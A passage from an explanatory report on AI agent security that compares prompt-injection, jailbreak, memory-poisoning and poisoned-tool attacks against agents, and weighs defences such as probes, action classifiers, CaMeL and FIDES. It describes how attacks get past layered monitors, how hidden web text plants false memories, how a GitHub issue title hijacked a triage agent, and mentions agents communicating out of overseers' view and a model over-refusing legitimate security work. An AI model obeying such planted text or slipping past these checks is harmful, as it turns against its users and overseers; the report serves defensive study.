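Logging false heart rate readings is a nuisance, but less serious than theft. Developers train their models to recognise credential theft and destructive commands, so a model that goes along with a pointless request might still refuse a dangerous one. If so, Argon's failure in 34% of scenarios would overstate the risk of serious harm.

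Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals so they could measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it knows what an attack looks like. In their view, an agent shouldn't call unrelated tools at a stranger's request even when no harm results. They also argue that harmless steps can be harmful in combination. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine for an administrator, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

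The argument about combined steps is correct, but the study tested only single calls. If an attack needed three calls and each had an independent 34% chance of success, all three would succeed about 4% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a text that works on the agent once may be more likely to work again, but the study did not measure this.

A better defence of the design is that harmful actions often look harmless. In the earlier example, marking a message as read made the user miss a deadline. A model that relies on spotting danger will fail against attacks like that one. The unrelated goals may even have made the attacker's job harder, since a request to log a heart rate looks odd in a tutoring booking.

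So the 34% is a fair measure of how often a very persistent attacker can make Argon do something its user didn't ask for, but a poor estimate of how often that attacker could steal a password. Argon's score of 2.3% on Gray Swan's harmful goals isn't a reliable estimate of that either, because those attacks didn't adapt and had only 15 attempts. Running the swarm on the same 100 scenarios with harmful goals would show how much the choice of goal matters.

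### A small test with Google's defences on

Kurakin and colleagues also ran one experiment against a product with its defences in place. They used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash, as Google sells it through its cloud service, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios where the attacker's goals are openly malicious. The swarm succeeded in 6 of the 80 (7.5%) within 25 queries. An existing open-source attack succeeded in 2.

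With so few scenarios, the rate for comparable tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%, and the difference between 6 and 2 could be chance. The result does show that even an adaptive attacker that isn't the strongest available can get through Google's defences with a modest number of queries.

It is harder to tell how much those defences helped. On the 100 synthetic scenarios, without the defences, GLM-5.3 had successfully attacked the same model about 89% of the time within 150 queries. But the AgentDojo test also had a smaller budget, harmful goals, and scenarios that had been public since 2024 and that developers may have used in training. Any of these differences could explain part of the drop from 89% to 7.5%, and Kurakin and colleagues don't report a run of the 80 scenarios with the defences off.

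## How much do the recommended safeguards add?

To measure what a safeguard adds, a tester has to run the same attacks on the same model with and without it. Anthropic publishes both results for coding, computer use and web browsing. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, safeguards cut the attack success rate by about two thirds in coding and about half in computer use. In web browsing, they cut it from 3.70% of attempts to zero.

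### Three paired tests

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic ran the tests without safeguards and then with probes on the incoming content.

Professional red-teamers (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses) wrote the injections for the browser test. Anthropic kept the 129 environments out of its training data and chose ones in which the agent would always see the attack. Each environment allowed ten attempts, and a program checked whether the harmful action had happened. The protected runs used auto mode, which adds the action classifier.

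The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking switched on. The numbers in brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

| Model | Coding: bare → probes (of 40) | Computer use: bare → probes (of 14) | Browser: bare → auto mode (of 129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% (13 → 4) | 0.54% → 0.25% (1 → 1) | 3.70% → 0% (11 → 0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% (23 → 15) | 7.14% → 5.11% (7 → 8) | 31.5% → 0.08% (81 → 1) |
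| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% (7 → 5) | 2.25% → 1.46% (4 → 4) | 0.93% → 0% (9 → 0) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% (8 → 11) | 0.82% → 0.46% (4 → 3) | 29.7% → 0% (71 → 0) |

In coding and computer use, a better model helped more than the probes did. In coding, attacks on Opus 4.8 with probes succeeded nearly four times as often as attacks on Opus 5 without them. In the browser, auto mode helped more than a better model did. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the attack success rate by a factor of about eight, while auto mode cut the number of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from roughly 400 to one.

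Mythos 5 resisted nearly every attack in coding, but almost 30% of attempts against it succeeded in the browser without safeguards. A customer who judged it by its coding result would have badly underestimated how much it depends on auto mode.

The Opus 5 result is weaker evidence about auto mode than it looks, because attacks worked in only 11 scenarios without safeguards. Even if auto mode stopped the attacks in all 11, it could still miss them in up to 24% of such scenarios (the 95% upper confidence limit). Opus 4.8, the older model, provides a better test because attacks worked on it in 81 scenarios without safeguards. With auto mode they worked in one, which puts the same limit at about 6%.

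The probes could account for most of the drop in successful attacks in the browser test too, even though it was the only one of the three tests to include an action classifier. Anthropic had seen a similar drop in February 2026 with safeguards that consisted mainly of detectors on incoming text. In 389 browser scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 49.36% without safeguards and in 1.54% with them. Those attacks combined known techniques, though, so they may have been easier to detect than the ones professionals wrote later.

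Because Cowork always runs the probes, the comparison also doesn't show what a Cowork user would gain by switching on auto mode.

### Where the safeguards barely helped

In coding, the probes barely reduced the number of successful attacks on Mythos 5, from about 36 in 8,000 attempts to 33. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11, but chance could easily account for the rise. A scenario where one attempt in 200 succeeds on average has a 37% chance of recording no successes in a run of 200 attempts, so it may be counted in one run and not in another.

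The success rate against Mythos 5 hardly fell, although the same probes cut successful attempts against the other three models by about 70%. The published rates don't show why. A probe only warns the model, so Mythos 5 may have responded less to the warnings. Alternatively, the probes may not detect the attacks that work on Mythos 5. The two explanations call for different fixes. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to report how often the probes flagged the attacks that succeeded.

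The probes were also less effective in computer use. With thinking off, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43%, but Anthropic notes that this is one more success in 2,800 attempts and not meaningful. With thinking on, successes fell from about 15 to 7, all in a single scenario each time. If it was the same scenario, its success rate fell from 7.5% to 3.5% per attempt, so an attacker would need about 20 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 9 without the probes. That gives some protection if each failed attempt risks discovery, but almost none against an attacker who can try 200 times unnoticed.

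The February results for Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer current, show the same pattern at higher rates. In computer use, the safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%. Within 200 attempts, Shade succeeded in 11 of the 14 scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and 8 (57.1%) with them. The reduction was larger in coding, where the safeguards cut the rate per attempt for Sonnet 4.5 from 18.3% to 1.6%.

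One possible reason for the difference is that a computer-use agent reads the screen as an image, where planted instructions may be harder for a detector to recognise. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the browser attacks also reached the agent through screenshots, and safeguards stopped nearly all of those.

Safeguards can also improve a lot while the model stays the same. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it tested the model in its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards from the extension's preview, and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards did almost nothing against this attacker, and with two or three thousand attempts in each condition, the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could be chance.

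VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* includes May 2026 browser test results for Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking on and never with thinking off. By July, Anthropic was reporting 0.08% for both settings. The rate without safeguards and with thinking on was 31.5% both times, so the change probably came from the safeguards, although it amounts to only about five attempts.

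Thinking made more difference than that, but it made attacks on Opus 4.8 more successful in the browser and less successful in coding. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without it. In coding, the rates were 7.03% with thinking and 17.44% without. Reports of scores measured with safeguards should therefore give the thinking setting as well as the safeguards used.

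### When two layers multiply their protection

Anthropic argues that the probes and the classifier in auto mode fail independently because they act at different points. The second layer helps less if the same attacks get past both.

Let A be the event that an attack gets past the probe and persuades the model, and B the event that the classifier allows the resulting action. The chance that the attack succeeds is

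P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If two layers are independent, getting past the first doesn't change an attack's chance of getting past the second. Suppose each layer, tested alone, lets through 100 of 1,000 attacks. If the layers are independent, the second would let through 10% of the 100 attacks that got past the first, so 10 would succeed. If the same 100 attacks could get past both layers, all 100 would succeed and the second layer would add no protection.

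Real layers are likely to fall in between. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 attacks resemble ordinary work so closely that each layer misses 90% of them, while each misses about 5.8% of the other 950. Each layer still lets through 100 attacks in total. But even if the layers' errors are independent within each group, about 44 attacks get past both, more than four times the 10 expected from simple multiplication. 40 or 41 of them come from the group of 50. An attacker who discovers that kind of attack will use only that kind and succeed 81% of the time.

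Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's auto mode against prompt injection, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). Johann Rehberger then built one targeted attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs.

Rehberger's web page led the agent through a series of reasonable-looking steps without telling it to do anything harmful, and the agent ended up running his code while trying to carry out an ordinary request. This left little to detect for a probe that searches for planted commands or a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour to be working as designed.

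Both results can be correct. Zero successes in 72 scenarios puts the success rate below about 4% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those tested. Rehberger used a different kind of attack. His sample is too small to estimate the success rate precisely, but it shows that an attack can get past both layers repeatedly.

Two layers are less likely to fail together when they act at different points, especially since Claude Code's classifier never receives the attacker's text. But both layers check whether something looks suspicious given the user's request, so an attack that looks like part of the task exploits the same weakness in both.

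Anthropic could test whether the layers are independent by running the browser attacks with neither layer, with the probes only, with the classifier only, and with both. If they are independent, the fraction of otherwise successful attacks that get past both should be about the product of the fractions that get past each alone. Anthropic has published figures only for neither layer and for both. For Opus 4.8, one in about 400 attacks that succeeded without the layers still succeeded in auto mode. That result is consistent with two independent layers that each let through 5%, but also with one layer that stops almost everything and another that stops nothing.

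The calculation is even less reassuring against an adaptive attacker. Shade was trained on earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it learned to evade the probes. Nasr and colleagues found that a detector can catch a much larger share of attacks aimed at the model than of attacks aimed at the detector.

### Newer models and other developers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and Anthropic reports in the system card that the model performed similarly or better on every injection test. Neither statement alone separates the model's contribution from that of its safeguards.

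The recommended setup has also changed. Developers can no longer turn thinking off in Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, and an open-source sandbox. The coding figures for Opus 5 come from a test with probes only, so they may understate the protection a coding agent now gets.

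Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work, followed in October. It came close to Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks on graphical interfaces. Probes have helped least on these tasks in the past. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) notes that most of these tests left out the additional production safeguards.

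There appear to be no public results comparing a current agent from OpenAI, Google or Meta with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's attacks is for a version with some safeguards on, and Google's small test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with its defences on has no matching run with them off. In February 2026, VentureBeat singled out Anthropic for publishing attack success rates by type of task, number of attempts and safeguard setting.

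Without paired figures from the other companies, a buyer can't tell whether an agent's resistance comes from the model, and so would carry over to a product built on the API, or from protections that may be missing there. The lack of figures doesn't mean that those companies' safeguards are weaker.

### What safeguards cost

A detector can catch more attacks by flagging more text, but it will then flag more harmless text as well. Anthropic's February update to its browser safeguards shows the choice it made. The updated version let slightly more attacks through than the one it replaced:

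| Model (standard thinking) | No safeguards | Previous safeguards | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.83% of scenarios | 0.26% | 0.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.20% | 1.03% | 1.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.36% | 1.54% | 2.06% |

In return, false alarms in real use fell to a fifteenth of their previous rate, and the checks caused less delay.

With the new detector, attacks on each model succeed in two more of the 389 scenarios. The reduction in false alarms affects far more people. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying rates, but suppose the old detector flagged 1.5% of harmless tool results and the new one flags 0.1%. In a job with 300 tool calls, the average number of false alarms would fall from 4.5 to 0.3. Several false warnings in every job slow an agent down and may lead it to treat pages it needs as unsafe. The trade looks sensible for most users. A bank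 might prefer the older detector, but customers usually can't choose.

False alarms also affect whether people keep a safeguard on. If a safeguard stops every attack but a quarter of users turn it off, a quarter of the original risk remains, assuming those users face the same attacks as everyone else. A less sensitive safeguard that stops 95% of attacks and that everyone keeps on would leave only 5%. The first case is plausible, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions once started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

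Anthropic didn't report how often the agent finished the user's task in any of its three paired tests, and the security figures don't show how much auto mode affects useful work. A safeguard can raise or lower the completion rate, and the hardening instructions in INFUSE did both.

Delay accumulates because the checks run at every step. If they added half a second to each tool call, the 300-call job would take two and a half minutes longer. Hardly anyone would notice the delay in an overnight job, but a user waiting for an agent to finish a task in a browser could.

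Confirmation prompts are the most burdensome safeguard per check because they take a person's time, and they add only delay if the user approves everything. Harmful requests are rare, which makes it hard to keep reading carefully. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a user sees 50 a day, the first harmful one will take an average of 200 days to appear. Adding more prompts can therefore make each one less likely to work. This is a reason to reserve confirmation for a few actions that users rarely take and would regret approving by mistake, such as sending money or permanently deleting data.

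### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

Detectors and trained models have to recognise dangerous text, and an attacker can keep trying until one of them misses it. Another approach leaves the model as easy to fool as before but limits what the text it reads can make the agent do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents a system of this kind called CaMeL.

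Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget file to the client whose address is in yesterday's meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: open the notes, extract the client's address, open the budget file, and send the file to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs a fact from a piece of text, it calls a second, "quarantined" model, which can read the notes but has no tools. This model has to return a value of a specified type, in this case an email address.
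3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security policies. A policy might say that a file may go only to people who already have permission to read it. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

An instruction in the notes to forward the whole inbox has no effect on the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the notes. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so CaMeL needs more than the separation. The interpreter would use the records and policies to stop the email, because the address would belong to someone without permission to read the budget.

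This protection remains as effective after repeated attempts because a correctly programmed rule gives the same result every time. An attack with a low success rate, by contrast, becomes more likely to work at least once the more often an attacker tries it.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with these guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. An earlier version had solved 67%. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which makes it slower and more expensive. These results come from 2025 models. Newer models may write better programs, so the gap in tasks solved could be smaller today.

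Some of the loss comes from CaMeL's design. The privileged model has to plan the whole task before any model has read the outside text, so it struggles when that text determines what to do next, as in "deal with whatever my landlord's email asks for". Here the user wants the agent to follow someone else's instructions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

Somebody also has to write the policies. A policy that is too loose lets the attacker's address pass the check, while overly strict policies keep the interpreter prompting for approval, so the protection again depends on a user who may click yes without reading.

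### FIDES: tracking what has influenced the agent

Microsoft's FIDES keeps more of the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Information-flow control is an older computer security method that labels data and tracks the labels as programs combine and copy the data.

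FIDES labels each piece of data with its integrity (whether it comes from a trusted source) and its confidentiality (who may see it). When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the lowest integrity and the strictest confidentiality among them. For example, a reply based on the user's request and a stranger's email counts as untrusted. If the agent also used a private salary file, only people allowed to see that file may receive the reply.

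If an agent simply read everything, a single web page would make its whole prompt untrusted, and a strict policy would forbid any important action from then on. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results:

1. A tool returns untrusted text. FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the model's own prompt stays trusted.
2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for example to save an attachment in a folder.
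3. If the model needs to know something about the text, it can put a question to a separate, isolated model, and FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed format such as yes or no.
4. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels. A policy can require that only trusted data has influenced the decision to take an important action, and that private data goes only to people allowed to read it.

Costa and colleagues report that agents completed a broad range of AgentDojo tasks under these rules. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the method as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically. "Deterministically" is accurate for the final check, because ordinary code makes that decision rather than a model that an attacker could manipulate. It doesn't rule out all harm from an attack.

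The labels have to be correct. If a company marks all internal email as trusted, an attacker who takes over one employee's account can give the agent orders. Restricting the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer also leaves the attacker some influence. If the user wants an alert whenever an urgent message arrives, a planted sentence can still turn the model's "yes" into "no", and the alert depends entirely on that answer.

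CaMeL has a comparable gap, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who can observe a program's behavior, such as how many times it requests a page, may be able to infer private data that the program never sent.

Neither system guarantees that what the agent tells its user is true. In the attack that hid an urgent deadline, a suitable policy in either system would stop the agent from marking the message as read, because an untrusted email shouldn't determine which messages the agent marks. But a quarantined model still has to read the attacker's email to summarise the inbox, and it can leave out the deadline.

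## How well do agents resist attacks other than prompt injection?

Besides prompt injection, an attacker can ask an agent directly to write malware, plant a false fact in its memory for a later task to retrieve, or give it false information through a tool or another agent. Of these attacks, developers mainly test harmful requests from users. The agent-safety chapter of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, covers malicious users and prompt injection but has no section on memory.

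### Users who ask for harm

A probe that scans incoming content finds nothing when the user is the attacker, so the first defence is the model's refusal. Anthropic tests this in Claude Code with 61 requests that break its usage policy, such as requests for malware or for software that secretly monitors someone. It ran each request ten times, with Claude Code's normal tools and system prompt but without the extra safeguards that may run in deployment. Opus 5 refused in 89.00% of the 610 runs and didn't refuse in about 67. The average doesn't show whether those 67 were spread over many requests or came from about seven that the model nearly always accepts.

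A second test, also run without added safeguards, gives the model graphical and command-line tools in a sandbox and asks it to do 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks, while Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%. Most of the improvement came on tasks such as compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents.

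Harmful requests are easier for models to refuse when they have no innocent reading. Anthropic's fully trained models refused to run simulated campaigns to suppress votes or inflame social divisions, so Anthropic had to measure this ability in versions with less safety training. Security work is harder to judge because the same network scan can serve an attacker or the network's owner. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

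### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, a user disguises a request that they expect the model to refuse. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. This probably overstates the progress, because the attacker models wrote the jailbreaks to get past earlier GPT models.

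Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This is a good check on whether the resistance generalises only if the two halves are scored separately. If the 91.5% comes from one of these tests, Astra might have refused every prompt from the familiar attackers but only 83% of those from the unfamiliar one.

OpenAI also used held-out attackers that converse with the model and change tactics after each answer. Astra resisted them more often than its predecessors did. Because these attackers differed considerably from those in training, this result is stronger evidence of general resistance than the result on the fixed set.

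OpenAI ran all of these tests without its production classifiers, so the 8.5% failure rate applies to only one layer of its defenses. In production, classifiers also check for misuse, and some of them use the model's internal activations. OpenAI also searches for abuse afterwards and limits access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Attacks by users of the product should therefore succeed less often. OpenAI expects these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security.

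Resistance to single-prompt attacks can be a poor predictor of resistance to attacks in longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 attacks in longer conversations. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against five of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
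| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok had nearly equal attack success rates on single prompts, but in conversation Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all single-prompt attacks but was the sixth most vulnerable model in conversation.

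The study doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the two tests used different prompts and techniques. The single prompts that worked most often asked for hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. A model with loose rules about language could do badly on those and still refuse more dangerous requests in conversation, which may explain Nova 2 Lite's results. The study also ran only about 97 conversations per model, and the roughly five attacks in each can't be treated as independent. A gap between 8% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

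Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and benefits if customers conclude that a model's own resistance isn't enough. They took their success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process without rechecking them. They also tested models without product safeguards and acknowledge that their prompts under-represent attacks involving tools. The study is still a reason to test agents over long sessions, but these limitations mean its rates don't apply to current agents.

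### False memories

Many agents save notes in one session and read them in later ones. In memory poisoning, an attacker adds a false note. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a 2026 demonstration in which the security company Forcepoint attacked a travel assistant with a web page that looked like advice on emergency bookings. The page contained text hidden from human visitors. A browser tool downloaded the page, and another program extracted all of its text and passed it to the model, which therefore couldn't tell which parts were hidden. The model saved the attacker's claims as useful facts and later, when the user asked for travel advice, recommended a fake provider.

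The false note arrives in the same way as an indirect injection, but it needn't contain any instruction, and it can do harm long after the page has gone. To work, the attack has to get through three stages:

P(success in a later task) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured these stages for GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 93 sequences averaging about nine sessions. In the first session, they added the attacker's text to one tool result. Every later session began with a fresh prompt and whatever the memory system retrieved, so the attack could continue only through memory.

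They also had GPT-5.6 Sol improve the attack texts by testing them in a separate practice environment, where it learned how the texts affected later sessions. The table gives the results for the improved texts.

| Memory system | Success in the first session | Later tasks in which memory returned the attack | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
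| A-MEM | 19.4% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |

An ordinary injection test stops after the first session, so it would have made the texts look much weaker after Sol improved them, although they did more harm later. With Graphiti, success in the first session fell from 23.1% to 4.3%, while the share of sequences in which the agent later did what the attacker wanted rose from 24.7% to 30.1%. With Mem0, success in the first session fell from 21.0% to 9.7%, and the share with a later success rose from 14.5% to 39.8%.

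This is strong evidence that resistance within one session doesn't predict resistance through memory. Sequences offer several chances for a later success, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the success rate per later task was also higher than the first-session rate in all five systems. Yang and colleagues chose the texts for their later effects, so Sol may have made them read like lasting preferences rather than orders for the current task.

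The memory system made a large difference even with the same model. Graphiti saved the attack in every run, but its searches return relations between facts rather than full records of past sessions, and they retrieved the attack in only 30.6% of later tasks. Luna acted on the retrieved attack 30.4% of the time with Graphiti, compared with 64.1% with Letta. Multiplying the two Graphiti rates gives the 9.3% in the table.

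False memories can also multiply, because an agent that follows one may save a record of what it did, which then looks like a precedent. With A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions in which the attack recurred included at least one entry that the system had written or altered after the first session. Deleting the original note would not have removed these entries.

A fuller memory made the attack succeed less often. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory and mixed tasks from four domains, the attack never succeeded with Letta. Memora had the highest rate, with the attack succeeding in 5.3% of later tasks, but it still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs. An agent that keeps its memory for months will carry out many tasks, so even a low success rate per task can make at least one successful attack likely.

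The study didn't test flagship models, the memory features built into products such as ChatGPT and Claude, or any defence. Its attacks also worked on three other small or inexpensive models, so the weakness isn't unique to Luna.

### How agents save and use memories

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. Across several types of attack, a false note reached OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases on average and Hermes's in 67%. In a follow-up session, a saved note influenced OpenClaw 17% of the time and Hermes 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

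Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. The attack therefore has one less stage at which it could fail in Hermes, and it places a stranger's claim in the system prompt, where models tend to give text the most weight.

OpenClaw and Hermes differed most on plausible false facts, such as a network guide that names the attacker's site as the normal place to re-enter a password. These got into OpenClaw's memory 8% of the time and into Hermes's 65% of the time. Hermes can also save a completed task as a reusable procedure. Attackers got a harmful step into a saved procedure in 58% of attempts, and Hermes later followed that step in 62% of those cases.

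Detectors built for prompt injection give only partial protection against memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tried four, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught 84% of those with explicit signs of manipulation but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks helped little. PIGuard's detection rate, for example, rose from 38% to 48%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

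A false fact contains little that a detector can recognise, so the proposed safeguards act when the agent saves or retrieves a memory. Forcepoint recommends scoring each new memory for risk, then rejecting risky ones, isolating them or asking the user about them. Dash and colleagues propose narrower rules about what an agent may save, and a record of where each entry came from. This record would extend FIDES's labels to later sessions, so that a note based on a stranger's page could inform an answer but not authorise a payment.

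*MemPoison* (2026) tested attacks on a range of open and closed models and found that existing checks at the moment of saving became much less effective once the attack went beyond a single false record. For instance, an attacker can plant several entries that are harmless until the agent retrieves them together.

Stricter memory may also be less useful. At the end of the test with 50 earlier conversations, Yang and colleagues asked the agent a question about them. The two systems with the most accurate recall, A-MEM (77%) and Memora (75%), were also the two in which the attack most often had a later effect. This could be chance, since there were only five systems, but a memory that is good at finding true facts may well be good at finding planted ones too.

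### Poisoned tools and other agents

An agent chooses its tools from a list of names and descriptions in its prompt. When a user connects an outside server through MCP, the server's owner writes the descriptions of its tools and runs their code. A dishonest owner can put instructions for the model into a description, return false results, or offer a tool that works as advertised but also keeps a copy of everything the agent sends it.

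Only the first of these resembles an ordinary injection. If a translation tool secretly keeps the user's documents, the agent has followed its user's request, and nothing in the tool's output would trigger a probe. The call would also look sensible to an action classifier, since the user installed the tool. Protection has to come from checking who runs a tool's server before connecting it and limiting the data the agent may send there. In Cowork, the network permissions don't cover tools connected through MCP, so these precautions matter even with the recommended safeguards on.

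Existing prompt injection scores are weak evidence about such attacks. Gray Swan's competition and Google's swarm both placed the attack in content returned by a legitimate tool. A model might disregard a malicious product review but still act on a malicious tool description, especially if the harness gives the description higher priority. Neither test measured how often this happens.

Another agent can also give an agent false information. For example, one agent might read web pages and report to a second, which has access to the user's accounts. An attacker who deceives the first agent may get a false claim into its report without reaching the second agent directly. The claim will have lost the odd wording or suspicious source that might have revealed that it was false.

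OpenAI measured a related risk by giving agents a browsing task without internet access but with a simulated message board. Messages on the board urged them to disclose private information, promise favours or approve improper access. Almost every agent found the board, as OpenAI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

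OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's 52% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in normal use. Astra's zero also has limits, because the messages were fixed and openly improper, and they came from strangers. In Gray Swan's tests, Astra still followed some planted text.

The measurements also omit communication between agents that work for the same user in the same Codex harness, although OpenAI noticed such communication in internal testing. Communication of this kind is the more dangerous case for a company that runs a team of agents, because each agent has good reason to trust reports from the others. Shared memory could also be a channel between agents, but Dash and colleagues did not study memory shared by several users.

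### Does resistance to injection carry over?

To resist injection, an agent must judge who wrote a request, such as a planted one to forward an email. To resist misuse, it must recognize requests that are wrong whoever makes them, such as one for malware. Anthropic has tested the same four models on both kinds of attack, so the results can be compared directly. The injection figures are for single attempts on the bare model with thinking on.

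| Model | Coding: injections that succeeded | Coding: malicious requests refused | Computer use: injections that succeeded | Computer use: harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 89.00% | 0.54% | 93.75% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 90.25% | 0.82% | 85.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 92.37% | 2.25% | 84.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 89.42% | 7.14% | 81.70% |

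In computer use, the models rank in the same order on both tests. In coding, the order differs only for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, whose rates of refusing malicious requests differ by about three runs out of 610. Yet injections in coding succeeded twelve times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. A low injection success rate may hint at which Claude model refuses malicious requests more reliably, but it is almost no use for estimating how often that model will refuse.

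Four models from one developer are a small sample, and a newer model can improve on both tests because its developer worked on both. Astra's better results than Sol's on injections and jailbreaks have the same problem, because OpenAI had trained Astra against both. Wallace and colleagues' early experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo is better evidence of a real connection, because training on the instruction hierarchy also helped against jailbreaks that the training hadn't covered.

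## What attacks have deployed agents met?

In February 2026, an attacker published a tampered version of Cline, a coding agent, most likely after hijacking a bot that sorted the project's bug reports. In May, another attacker got two chatbots to give away cryptocurrency worth about $150,000. In both cases, the public record shows a real loss and, at least in outline, how an agent contributed to it. Most other evidence is weaker, consisting of researchers' reports of flaws with no known victims, instructions planted on web pages, and a public challenge that nobody won.

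### Confirmed losses

Anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug in a public project by opening an "issue". Cline's developers used Claude Code to sort incoming issues. According to Willison (2026), Claude Code ran whenever someone opened an issue, its prompt included the issue's title, and its settings allowed it to run shell commands. A stranger could therefore put an instruction in the title and have Claude Code carry it out.

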